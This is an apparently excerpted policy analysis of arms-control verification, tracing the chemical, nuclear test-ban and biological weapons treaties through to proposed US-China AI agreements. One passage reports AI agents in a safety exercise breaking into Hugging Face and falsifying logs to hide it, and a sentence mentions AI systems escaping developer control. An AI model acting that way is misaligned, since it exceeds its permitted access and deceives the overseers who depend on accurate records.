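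Opponents argued that very small or muffled tests could escape detection, and feared that the United States could not keep its own nuclear weapons reliable without testing them. Clinton had offered safeguards, including continued funding for the weapons laboratories and a right to withdraw if the government could no longer certify the weapons it relied on. One senator who supported the treaty admitted that the programme for maintaining the weapons without tests was not perfect, but considered both it and the verification "reasonably effective", in a speech published by GovInfo, the US government's document service. He thought the United States would be much better off if everyone's testing was limited, because it had an enormous lead in nuclear weapons.

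| | Chemical weapons, 1997 | Nuclear tests, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Republican votes in favour | 29 | 4 |
| What monitoring might miss | Small-scale production | Very small or muffled tests |
| What the United States would give up | Weapons it was already destroying | Tests it had stopped but might want to resume |
| What would happen if the Senate refused | The treaty would take effect without the United States | The treaty could not take effect |

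Monitoring could miss small violations in both cases, so that flaw alone cannot explain why Republican support fell from 29 votes to four. Complying now carried more risk, because without tests a president might one day have to rely on weapons that nobody could be sure would work. There was also no deadline after which refusal would have had serious consequences. Two votes are too few to separate the effects of these causes from each other, or from the effect of relations between Clinton and the Republicans.

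Clinton accused the Republicans of "reckless partisanship", a charge that Owens (1999) disputes in *The Senate Rejects Junk Arms Control*. The near party-line vote makes the charge plausible, but Richard Lugar's opposition counts against it because he had led Republican support for the chemical weapons treaty. An article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1999) called his decision to oppose the test ban its "kiss-of-death", since a two-thirds majority was inconceivable without him. Senators from both parties also tried to postpone the vote, including John Warner, a Republican who opposed the treaty as written.

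After the vote, Clinton promised to continue the American testing moratorium. According to International Information Programs' *Republicans Want Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1999), most of the Republicans who had rejected the treaty also supported the moratorium and thought the Senate might approve a test ban in the future. The United States therefore continued to refrain from testing, but without the treaty's inspections, as the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* complains.

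### Telling a sincere objection from a pretext

Someone who objects to flawed verification should be able to name a standard that monitoring could feasibly meet. Grams applied one when he voted for START II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, because he thought the United States could detect significant violations. Condition 33 did not set a feasible standard, since nobody expected the United States to meet it. The Reagan administration eventually said that a complete nuclear test ban was not a priority even if monitoring could verify it satisfactorily, which made clear that verification was not the main obstacle.

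An objector who would refuse even perfect monitoring may be sincere. Like the leading state in the earlier example, the objector may expect to lose little without an agreement. The disagreement is then about how dangerous a race would be, and the debate should address that danger rather than monitoring.

It also matters whether objectors apply the same standard to the risk of having no agreement. In 1997 anyone who worried about a hidden ton of nerve agent had to explain how rejecting the treaty would make it easier to find. Jon Kyl of Arizona, who said in the Congressional Record that opposition to the treaty was principled, could point to an alternative bill the Senate had passed the week before, which called for sanctions on violators and tighter cooperation on chemical exports. The two sides could then properly argue about which policy would work better, and supporters of the treaty replied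 that such measures had already failed to stop chemical weapons from spreading.

The Republicans who rejected the test ban but backed the moratorium could reasonably hold both positions, even though a moratorium without inspections is even harder to verify. The treaty was meant to be permanent, while a president can end a moratorium at any time, so a senator could demand stronger monitoring for the treaty.

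Standards that change when the other party takes office deserve more suspicion. In 2007 Paula DeSutter, an assistant secretary of state under George W. Bush, said START's detailed weapons lists and verification measures were no longer necessary. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, contrasts this with her later criticism of the next administration for letting the treaty expire. Relations with Russia had worsened by then, so she could have had a good reason to change her mind.

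Supporters should face the same questions, because a senator who cannot think of any flaw that would change their vote from yes to no is not weighing verification either.

The test can show whether better monitoring would win votes, but not whether an objection is correct. Muffled nuclear explosions were possible whatever Teller's motives were. During the 1997 debate, Daniel Patrick Moynihan recalled that in 1919 the Senate's opponents of the Treaty of Versailles included "irreconcilables", who would have rejected it in any form, and others who wanted changes. President Wilson refused to make even modest concessions to the second group, and lost. Negotiators who spend years improving sensors to satisfy irreconcilables will not win their votes.

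### Whose consent an AI agreement would need

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about advanced AI, but not to limit it. If an American president negotiated a binding treaty, it would need 67 votes in a full Senate. A party with 53 seats would need 14 votes from the other side even if all its own members voted for the treaty. Those 14 senators could set the standard of proof for everyone, as Henry Jackson and a few others did during SALT II by concentrating on what American intelligence could monitor.

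A president could instead submit an agreement to both houses of Congress, where it would need only simple majorities. Nixon did this with part of SALT I. The Senate dislikes this method, and in 1997 it declared that it would consider an agreement only as a treaty if it limited American armaments in a militarily significant way. It is debatable whether a cap on AI training limits "armaments". A president who said it did not would make the agreement easier to pass, but might also persuade undecided senators that the White House was trying to evade them.

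AI companies would probably want the protections that the chemical industry received. The 1997 conditions require a search warrant when the owner of an American site refuses an inspection, and they forbid sending samples collected in the United States to foreign laboratories. An equivalent rule for AI might stop data-centre records from leaving the country, but inspectors might need to re-run a sample of the recorded jobs at a neutral site abroad. A legislature that adds a condition to protect its own firms should also expect the other side to use it. If China copied this rule, American inspectors might have to check Chinese records in China.

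The chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying out would have cost it sales. AI companies would have a similar reason to support an agreement if countries outside it lost access to chips or customers. Without such a penalty, a company that expects to win the AI race has much less to gain from inspection.

Public support helps, but it did not decide either Senate vote. One senator said as many as 84% of Americans favoured the chemical weapons treaty. In International Information Programs' *Gore Statement on US Senate Rejection of Test Ban Treaty* (1999), Vice-President Al Gore claimed "the overwhelming support of the American people" for the test ban, which the Senate had rejected. A poll in favour of limiting AI would also be weak evidence of how many undetected violations people would accept.

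China's government does not need the consent of an opposition party. Krass observed that Soviet leaders could accept an imperfectly verifiable agreement more easily than Americans could, because only a few people near the top needed reassurance. The same is probably true in China. But closed governments can also keep their own diplomats uninformed. In the early SALT talks, Soviet diplomats knew little about their own country's weapons, and their military colleagues were reluctant to tell them. Chinese diplomats might likewise promise access to computing facilities that they know little about, and foreign governments would find it hard to tell whether the army had agreed.

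### Doubts about China that are more than politics

Some doubts about verifying China's compliance would remain even if nobody in Washington had a political motive for raising them. Outsiders learn a great deal about American programmes from newspapers, budget documents and congressional hearings. They learn much less about China's. Christopher Ford, who worked on arms control in the first Trump administration, says in *Arms Control Challenges in Strategic Technology Competition* (2025) that monitoring by citizens who report on their own governments works best in free countries and worst in the authoritarian ones most likely to break the rules. An agreement that relied heavily on whistleblowers would therefore be better at detecting American violations than Chinese ones.

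Ford also thinks that China's leaders see technology as the key to world power. In his reading, they believe that Britain and then the United States dominated the world because each led an industrial revolution, and they intend China to lead the next one through AI. If he is right, they see a very large gain in secretly pulling ahead, and deterring them from a violation would take better monitoring than deterring a less ambitious country from the same violation.

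Ford's technical objections are just as serious. Inspectors could count missile silos, but the most important features of a military AI system may exist only in its code. Showing inspectors the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would be like handing them the weapon. Revealing the training data could help an adversary corrupt it. Ford says he has "no idea" how to verify a treaty on military AI while private companies everywhere are building similar systems.

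These objections look sincere by the test above, because their strength depends on the agreement. They are very strong against a ban on military AI software, but weaker against a limit on large training runs, which inspectors might check without seeing any weights. Ford also accepts that evidence alone cannot determine how much certainty is enough, because that depends on how much a violation would matter and whether false alarms or missed violations are worse. But he does not want governments to choose the facts too. Analysts should report a violation even if their leaders would rather ignore it, and should refuse to invent one when their leaders want it.

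Daley expects some technical demands on an AI agreement to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". Suppose the Senate would approve a limit of 10^26 FLOP only if the president could certify high confidence in finding any hidden cluster of 1,000 chips within a month. The condition looks like a pretext, because satellites cannot do that and such a cluster, with the chips in the earlier examples, would need about eight years to finish a forbidden run. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, two years of progress would cut the time to less than 11 months. A cluster of that size would then start to matter, and the same demand could be prudent.

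Daley suggests that both sides agree on which cheating methods to test before anyone runs the tests, to make such disputes harder to manufacture. Independent teams would then repeat the experiments, and researchers would disclose who paid for them and how uncertain the results were. Some of the work would have to stay secret, because a detailed account of how to evade monitoring would help a violator. A panel that both sides trusted could review that part and publish only its conclusions. Senators would still disagree about how much risk to accept, but they would find it harder to pick only the evidence that suits them.

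## What happens after a flawed agreement takes effect

A government signs an agreement based on estimates, and later events give some evidence of how good those estimates were. One bad outcome does not prove that signing was a mistake. In one of the earlier examples, an agreement with worthless monitoring was still worth signing, even though it had a 30 percent chance of turning out worse than no agreement. It is fairer to ask what the government knew when it signed and how much harm the flaw did before anyone could fix it.

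### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. The Washington Times (2025) puts its membership at 189 states. The convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

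Governments accepted this partly because few thought they were giving up much. Biological weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them. A country with nuclear weapons also had another way to deter a biological attack. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, find that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. They point out that states have widely condemned chemical weapons, while nuclear disarmament remains out of reach even though nuclear weapons are far more horrible.

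President Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in November 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. The Senate then held the treaty for more than two years because of a separate dispute over herbicides and tear gas. When the Ford administration revived it in 1974, Fred Iklé, the head of the US arms control agency, admitted its "limited verifiability" in *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. He warned senators not to treat it as a precedent where "these special conditions would not obtain", but argued that refusing to ratify would throw away a benefit, since other countries would be promising not to make weapons the United States had already given up.

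In the formula, this means V, the loss from a missed violation, was about the same as L0, the loss with no agreement. The United States was not going to rebuild its biological weapons in either case, so a secret Soviet programme would leave it about as badly off with the treaty as without it. On that assumption, signing was sensible even if cheating was likely, provided the treaty did not lead the United States to neglect its defences and intelligence.

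### The Soviet programme and the failed protocol

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly built a very large biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments had no right to inspect the site. Defectors eventually exposed the programme, as Wasil and colleagues note. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed, 20 years after the treaty opened for signature.

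*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reports that the United States, Britain and Russia then set up a three-way process to bring Russia into full compliance. Nine years after Yeltsin's admission, Roberts still listed Russia with Iraq and North Korea as a compliance problem.

During the 1990s, the convention's members also negotiated a protocol that would have added legally binding checks. Susan Koch, a US Defense Department official, explained in testimony published by International Information Programs that these checks would be weak because even small amounts of a biological weapon can matter militarily, and a state can make them quickly. Brown's "double bind" therefore fails, because a violation can be small enough to hide and still large enough to matter. Koch nevertheless called the protocol "important and useful" because it would make biological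 work more open and so strengthen confidence in compliance.

The United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the talks collapsed. Wasil and colleagues attribute an American rejection of biological verification to worries about companies' proprietary information. In the floor-and-ceiling model, this means that catching a violator required more access than an important inspected state would accept.

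### Fifty years without verification

Members of the convention put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In December 2025 it failed to finish its report, and Russia blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that followed.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports from Geneva, records that delegates at the August 2026 session had settled about 93.5% of the draft text, either formally or in informal talks. All of that text is provisional, and states can drop their earlier concessions if they don't agree on the whole. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the part on verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working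 to Keep Up* adds that states remain sharply divided over controls on exports of biological materials and technology.

The group has one more session, from December 7 to 11, before a review conference in 2027. Even if that session succeeds, the draft would only create another group to develop verification measures. The chair warned that unless the 2027 conference could put some decisions into effect at once, they might have to wait until the next one, in 2032.

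In September 2025, President Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. Fluegel (2025) called the announcement unexpected. American officials held a follow-up event in Geneva that December. According to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, an article on the chemical and biological weapons blog The Trench, the officials listed many uses for AI, such as helping states fill in their voluntary declarations, but hardly mentioned verification and handed out no plan.

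### Would the world have been worse off without it?

The Soviet Union would probably have had a biological weapons programme even without the Biological Weapons Convention, since the treaty did so little to stop it. Nixon had already decided to give up the US weapons, so the treaty did not lead the United States to disarm under a false sense of security. It is not known how many other states would have built these weapons without a legal ban.

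CBW Events credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming as widespread as many commentators had feared. That may be right, but the weapons' low military value, which made the treaty easy to sign, would also have discouraged states from building them. Either explanation would account for the small number of known programmes, so that number is not evidence for one over the other.

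In the 1980s, when no treaty banned the possession of chemical weapons, Iraq used them on a large scale in its war with Iran. Nobody used biological weapons in anything like the same way in any war of that period. This is slight evidence in favour of the Biological Weapons Convention, but chemical weapons were also much more useful on a battlefield, so the comparison is very rough.

The convention also gave Washington and London grounds to ask Russia for an explanation in 1992, because without it the Soviet programme would have broken no promise not to make such weapons. Accepting the flaw in 1972 looks reasonable, mainly because the United States gave up so little under the treaty. The case would be much weaker for a country that had given up a valuable weapon in return for the Soviet promise. An AI agreement that stopped a country from training its best systems would put it closer to that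 position.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Nuclear safeguards also began with a serious gap, and governments later closed much of it. Under the standard agreement of the 1970s, states declared their nuclear material and IAEA inspectors checked the declared sites, but the inspectors had very little power to look for undeclared ones.

Baker collects experts' explanations for this gap but notes that the experts usually offer little evidence. Negotiators apparently expected national intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them. They also thought most states would find it too difficult to build everything a weapons programme needed, that governments would refuse to let inspectors roam, and that inspectors had no good way to search anyway. Iraq proved the expectation about intelligence agencies wrong. Baker thinks the other beliefs were true at the time, but not for long.

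Iraq's secret nuclear programme operated in buildings next to sites that inspectors were visiting, and it came close to producing a weapon. Outsiders discovered it only because a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, inspectors might have gone on approving its declared sites until it had a bomb.

The IAEA first responded by starting to use powers it already had under the old agreements, such as asking for the designs of new plants earlier and taking samples to test for traces of nuclear material. It then drafted the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its governing board approved in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must declare much more, including workshops that make centrifuges and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples anywhere else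 in the country, although a state that cannot provide access may try to satisfy them by other means.

The IAEA still relies mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. The Additional Protocol helps mainly by letting inspectors act on those tips. By 2021, 132 states had both the standard safeguards agreement and the protocol in force, but for 60 of them the agency had not finished assessing whether they had undeclared nuclear activities.

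### What a clean record can prove

Baker's review covers safeguards, American-Russian treaties and nuclear test bans. In each group, the strongest system in wide use had no known major failure, but weaker earlier systems missed serious violations. The table shows that some of these systems have faced few challenges.

| Strongest system | What it has faced | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards with the Additional Protocol | Undeclared nuclear work in Iran, which inspectors found | Nobody knows how long the work went unnoticed |
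| INF Treaty, START and New START | One alleged secret and serious violation, Russia's banned missile | Neither side is thought to have tried to keep far more long-range weapons than the treaties allowed |
| Global network for detecting nuclear tests | Six known North Korean tests, all detected | North Korea announced the tests |

A perfect record over a few cases is weak evidence that a verification system is reliable. A system that catches only half of all violations has a one-in-two chance of a perfect record after one violation and a one-in-eight chance after three. The test network's six detections are better evidence, since a network that caught 61% of such tests would have only about a 5% chance of catching six in a row. But a state trying to hide a test might set off a smaller bomb or muffle the explosion.

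Failures that nobody has discovered do not appear in the record. Baker replies that nuclear secrets tend to come out. A state that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has to let others know about it, and most states that built one revealed it fairly quickly. New governments also sometimes reveal what old ones hid.

This reply works better for old violations than new ones. Suppose each violation that inspectors miss has a 70% chance of coming to light within 20 years. If two violations had happened 20 years ago, the chance that both were still secret would be 9%. If both had happened last year, they would very probably still be secret. The argument also applies poorly to AI, because a state could use a secret model for research or hacking without ever announcing it.

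There is better evidence that inspections affect where states cheat. Baker counts seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which barred them from doing so. None tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a site under standard safeguards, and most used secret sites. Since these governments clearly wanted weapons, inspections probably deterred them from diverting material at the safeguarded sites and pushed the work elsewhere. Close monitoring of known data centres could have the same two effects.

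### Why safeguards improved and the convention did not

Baker found that every strong system grew out of a weaker one. Safeguards, for example, covered only research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to start with a modest AI agreement, but the finding covers only systems that became strong. A negotiator choosing a weak agreement also needs to know how many weak agreements never did, as happened with the Biological Weapons Convention.

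The two systems faced similar shocks within about a year of each other, so discovering a violation cannot by itself explain the difference.

| | Nuclear safeguards | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| **Shock** | Iraq's programme, 1991 | Russia's admission, 1992 |
| **Existing powers to widen** | Inspection powers that the IAEA had not used | None |
| **Standing body** | An agency with inspectors and a governing board | No inspectorate |
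| **Consent to stronger rules** | Each state accepts the protocol for itself | Consensus of the members |

The IAEA could act at once because it already had inspectors and unused powers, while the convention's members would have had to create both. Consent mattered even more, because a state that disliked the Additional Protocol could refuse to join but could not stop others from joining. The drawback is that the states most in need of inspection can stay out or leave, as Iran did when it stopped applying the protocol.

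The most influential countries also had less to lose, which probably helped. The five recognised nuclear powers pushed for stronger safeguards that would fall mainly on others, although they volunteered some of their own civilian plants for inspection to ease complaints of unfairness. A biological protocol would have applied to American laboratories and companies as fully as to anyone else's. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have the same difficulty, since each government would have to open its own data centres further to see more of the other's.

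The technology made a difference too. Uranium leaves traces that inspectors can find years later, whereas a laboratory can grow a dangerous germ in small amounts with ordinary equipment. Better institutions would not have removed that problem. In this respect, a limit on chips is more like nuclear safeguards, while a limit on AI research is more like the Biological Weapons Convention.

### After detection, what?

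Fred Iklé, who defended the convention in 1974, had written about violations long before he ran the arms control agency. He followed a 1960 study for RAND with a January 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts quotes at length. Iklé argued that even a very high chance of detection will not deter a government thinking of cheating "if it thinks it can discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

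Military measures that only restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement deter poorly, because the violator gains if it gets away with cheating and is no worse off if it doesn't. Iklé summed up the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In a punitive response, the injured country might build up its forces until the violator is in a weaker position than before it cheated. Punitive measures deter better, but the injured country has to pay for the build-up and risk a faster arms race.

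In the earlier example, the chance of punishment had to be above 40% to deter cheating. If monitoring catches 90% of violations but governments respond to only four in ten of those, a violator faces a 36% chance of punishment, which is too low to deter cheating. If governments always responded, monitoring that caught only 60% of violations would be enough.

Iklé doubted that democracies would respond reliably to violations. He thought people around the world would soon forget a violation, and the injured country might not want to endanger long-term policies that seemed more important than a violation that had already happened. The aftermath of the Soviet biological programme fits this well. By the time the evidence became conclusive, Russia had a new government that the West wanted to support, so the West responded with a cooperative process rather than punishment. That may well have been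 wise, but it would not have deterred later violators.

Roberts adds two difficulties that Iklé did not foresee. In an agreement among many states, most are not threatened by any particular violation. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's. Allies may also distrust the accuser's evidence. The Reagan administration claimed that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to convince many friendly governments, which then became more sceptical of later American accusations.

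### Protections in case verification fails

The parties can reduce this uncertainty by agreeing on responses in advance. For example, they could decide that a confirmed violation of a certain size will suspend chip sales to the violator, so that nobody has to build a coalition during the crisis. They would still have to agree that the violation had happened, and an inspection report may persuade governments that would not be persuaded by another country's secret intelligence.

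States also keep their own intelligence services running, because spies can find sites that inspectors would never have known to visit. The United States and the Soviet Union relied entirely on their own intelligence to check the SALT agreements. The Soviet biological programme shows the risk of depending on it, since definite proof took many years and came from defectors.

Most arms treaties have a withdrawal clause. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, on questionable procedural grounds, and tested its first bomb three years later. The clause lets a violator leave openly once it has got what it needs from membership. But the required notice also warns other states, and a state with no legal way out might cheat in secret instead.

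For AI, three months' notice of withdrawal could be too long for an honest state responding to a violation, yet give rivals too little time to prepare when a state leaves for other reasons. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, then after two years the hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would finish its forbidden run in 32 days. A state that discovered the run on its first day and gave notice would still be in the notice period when the run ended. An agreement could therefore let a party suspend its own limits immediately after a confirmed major violation, but require long notice for any other withdrawal. However, if each party could confirm violations by itself, a government that wanted to leave could avoid the notice period by inventing one.

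A right to respond to violations is of little use to a state that lacks the means to do so. When Britain, France and the Soviet Union joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol against the use of poison gas and germs in war, they declared that it would stop binding them if others broke it. They could threaten to retaliate in kind because the protocol banned only use and let them keep stockpiles. An AI agreement that required states to destroy their chips would remove this ability to respond. Requiring states to switch their chips off would preserve it, but a violator could also quickly switch its chips back on.

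Some treaty provisions protect the inspected state. START I let either side suspend nearly all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis, so that inspections would not reveal where those forces were. This made the treaty safer to sign, but it allowed monitoring to stop just when each side would most want to know what the other was doing.

None of these protections preserves an agreement when a party wants to end it for other reasons. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran began to exceed the limits as American sanctions tightened. Russia stopped New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads and missiles, but they no longer had the inspections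 to check this.

### Is there time to repair an AI agreement?

The gap in nuclear safeguards lasted about 20 years before Iraq's secret weapons program exposed it, and the IAEA took another six to produce a model protocol. States then joined one at a time. This slow process was fast enough because building a bomb in secret also took years.

AI would leave much less room. If algorithms tripled in efficiency each year, the chips needed for the same forbidden training run would fall from 10,000 to about 14 in six years. At the slowest rate given earlier, a 1.8-fold gain each year, they would fall to about 300. A six-year projection is too uncertain to take literally, but inspectors who spent six years gaining the right to search for large hidden clusters would probably find that much smaller ones now mattered.

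Diplomacy under consensus rules can be slower still. Countries meeting in Geneva in 2026 gave themselves until 2028 to work out a possible accord on autonomous weapons, which they had already been discussing for over a decade (Associated Press, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, published by WFTV). "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, who also chairs the working group on the Biological Weapons Convention.

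The IAEA's quick use of its existing powers after 1991 suggests a better route. An AI agreement could give inspectors broad authority at the start but let them use only a little of it until evidence or technical progress justified more. Baker likewise recommends a first system with flexible powers that can close its gaps quickly once there is political will. Governments have good reason to hesitate over consenting to inspections whose full extent they could not foresee. The negotiators of the original nuclear safeguards worried instead that states might use flexible rules to weaken the system.

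The parties could also have the agreement expire after a short period, such as two years, unless they renewed it. They would have to review its flaws regularly, and a government could accept a gap that it would never tolerate in a permanent treaty. But each renewal would also give every party a chance to leave or demand new concessions.

Governments can also repair a flawed agreement only if they learn about the flaw in time. The world found out about Iraq's nuclear programme before Iraq had produced a weapon. With AI, the first clear sign of a missed violation might be the finished system in use. A government therefore shouldn't sign an agreement it considers too weak in the hope of strengthening it later, unless the agreement already provides a way to strengthen it or the government could accept the original flaws.

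## Three kinds of AI agreement weighed against their flaws

The AI agreements under discussion in 2026 range from an emergency channel between two governments to a worldwide halt. The more an agreement restrains its parties, the more a government loses if its rival secretly breaks it. A gap in monitoring that hardly matters in one agreement can therefore be a good reason to refuse another.

### Reporting incidents without verification

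When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House called the talks, which would cover risks and benefits, a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the State Council said "in November 2026".

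"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for all AI. The White House said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed to use the term, while China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* Neither government announced any limit on AI development, or any way to check whether the other was reporting what it should.

The exchange due by November would be the second. China's commerce ministry said the first took place during trade talks in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*,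 2026).

Xi and Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination against its safety risks and said it must always remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue or whether the incident channel is working yet. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

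The summit's most specific result was a pledge on military AI, which Bessent described on television the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions from him, one that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that use AI, and another that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. A drone that chose its own targets during an attack ordered by a general would break the first version but not the second. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) adds that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

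The incident channel addresses the danger that one country will mistake the other's accident for an attack. In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents, which were built on OpenAI's models and were taking part in a safety exercise, tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to the American broadcaster VOA. If they had broken into a Chinese hospital's computers, the Chinese government would have had to guess whether the US government was responsible.

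Experts who spoke to VOA disagreed about what should trigger a report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The first rule could produce a steady flow of reports, while the second might produce one every few years.

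Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. Even then, companies could report only the incidents they had noticed. OpenAI's technical report dates the Hugging Face attack to July 11–13, but the company did not find out until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out.

### Why a hotline can do without inspectors

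The political scientist Erica Lonergan argues in War on the Rocks (2026) that the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that rivals take to share information and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She does not consider them arms control because they would not restrain AI development or change the balance of power between the two countries, and they have no verification or enforcement.

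Her main precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In October 2016 President Obama used it to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. These messages did not need inspections to be useful, although Putin was free to ignore Obama's warning.

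Lonergan is right to judge the channel by this standard. A government that joins it gives up almost nothing, so if its rival conceals an incident, the government is about as badly off as it would have been without the channel. In the expected-loss formula, V is close to L0 and K is small, so such an agreement can survive a lot of cheating.

The channel can still do harm if a government reads too much into silence. Suppose an AI system from one country attacks the other, and the attack is equally likely to be accidental or deliberate. Suppose the responsible country reports 60% of its accidents and passes off 10% of its deliberate attacks as accidents. A report then raises the chance of an accident from 50% to 86%, but silence lowers it to 31%. If the country is silent only because a company has not yet noticed the accident, the channel has made an accident look more like a deliberate attack.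 Officials should therefore be able to use the channel to ask questions as well as to volunteer reports.

A report can also expose a weakness, because an account of how an agent got into a hospital's computers could help someone do it again. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect such information. They could also stop using the channel. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that it had promised under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement. Lonergan sees some value even when a country stops sharing, since a departure from expected behaviour can be an early warning.

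The pledge on military decisions is harder to check than incident reporting, because after a missile strike an outsider has almost no way to tell whether an officer or a machine approved it. Both governments have a reason to keep the pledge, since neither wants software to start a war between them. But an army that fears losing to faster automated weapons would also have a reason to break it.

Few people would object strongly to an incident channel, though companies may dislike mandatory reporting and intelligence agencies will want to control what the reports contain. Trump accepted the channel although he also said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that September's limited results might be close to the most the US-China relationship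 can bear.

The reporting channel is better than nothing as long as it sometimes produces useful reports, neither side treats silence as proof of guilt, and nobody relaxes other precautions because of it. It would do little about a secret training run, or about a system that escapes its developers' control without first causing a reportable incident. Lonergan warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself, and that may suit a government under pressure to do something about AI.

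### Declaring large training runs in advance

The agreement that Daley uses as a test case would give earlier warning than an incident report, which arrives after something has gone wrong. The United States and China would each declare any training run that used chips covered by the agreement and exceeded a set amount of computation, before the run began. Runs of that size would be illegal unless the developer had declared them and opened them to monitoring. The agreement would not cap the size of runs, so either country could train as large a model as it liked after telling the other.

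National law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that show any tampering. A secretariat governed jointly by the two countries would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If something did not match, the secretariat could ask for managed access. The parties would settle in advance what counted as a significant breach and what would follow. Daley mentions tighter inspections and suspending reciprocal market access as possible penalties.

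The danger here is strategic surprise. A government that suddenly discovers a much more capable foreign system may start a crash programme of its own, with little time for safety. Suppose a developer declares a 90-day training run 30 days before it starts. The other country has 120 days before the model is finished. If its spies had instead discovered the run on day 60 of training, it would have had only 30 days.

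The same figures show the harm from cheating. If one side declares its run and the other hides one, the cheater gets 120 days of warning and the honest side gets 30. The honest side is at a real disadvantage and may also have revealed something about how its laboratories work. But it has kept developing AI, so it can respond from a position not much weaker than it would have had without the agreement.

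Inspectors would need to check that declared training runs were what the developers claimed and that nobody was conducting large undeclared ones. The worst flaw in this monitoring is that it could miss hidden clusters, as explained earlier. Models can also improve without another large training run, so a government could receive every declaration on time and still be surprised by advances in another country's models.

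### What a leader would gain from giving warning

Daley attaches demanding conditions to this bargain. Both countries must expect AI development to continue, and neither can expect a small, temporary lead to produce a lasting monopoly. The burden of responding to a surprise in an emergency must also outweigh the benefit of concealment.

A lead can prevent an agreement even when those conditions hold. Suppose a secret advance is worth 20 to the country that makes it and costs 30 to the country it surprises. If each country expects to make two such advances, each loses 20 overall, so both would prefer to give warning. If the leading country expects to make three and its rival one, the leader will refuse, because it gains 30 overall from secrecy while the rival loses 70.

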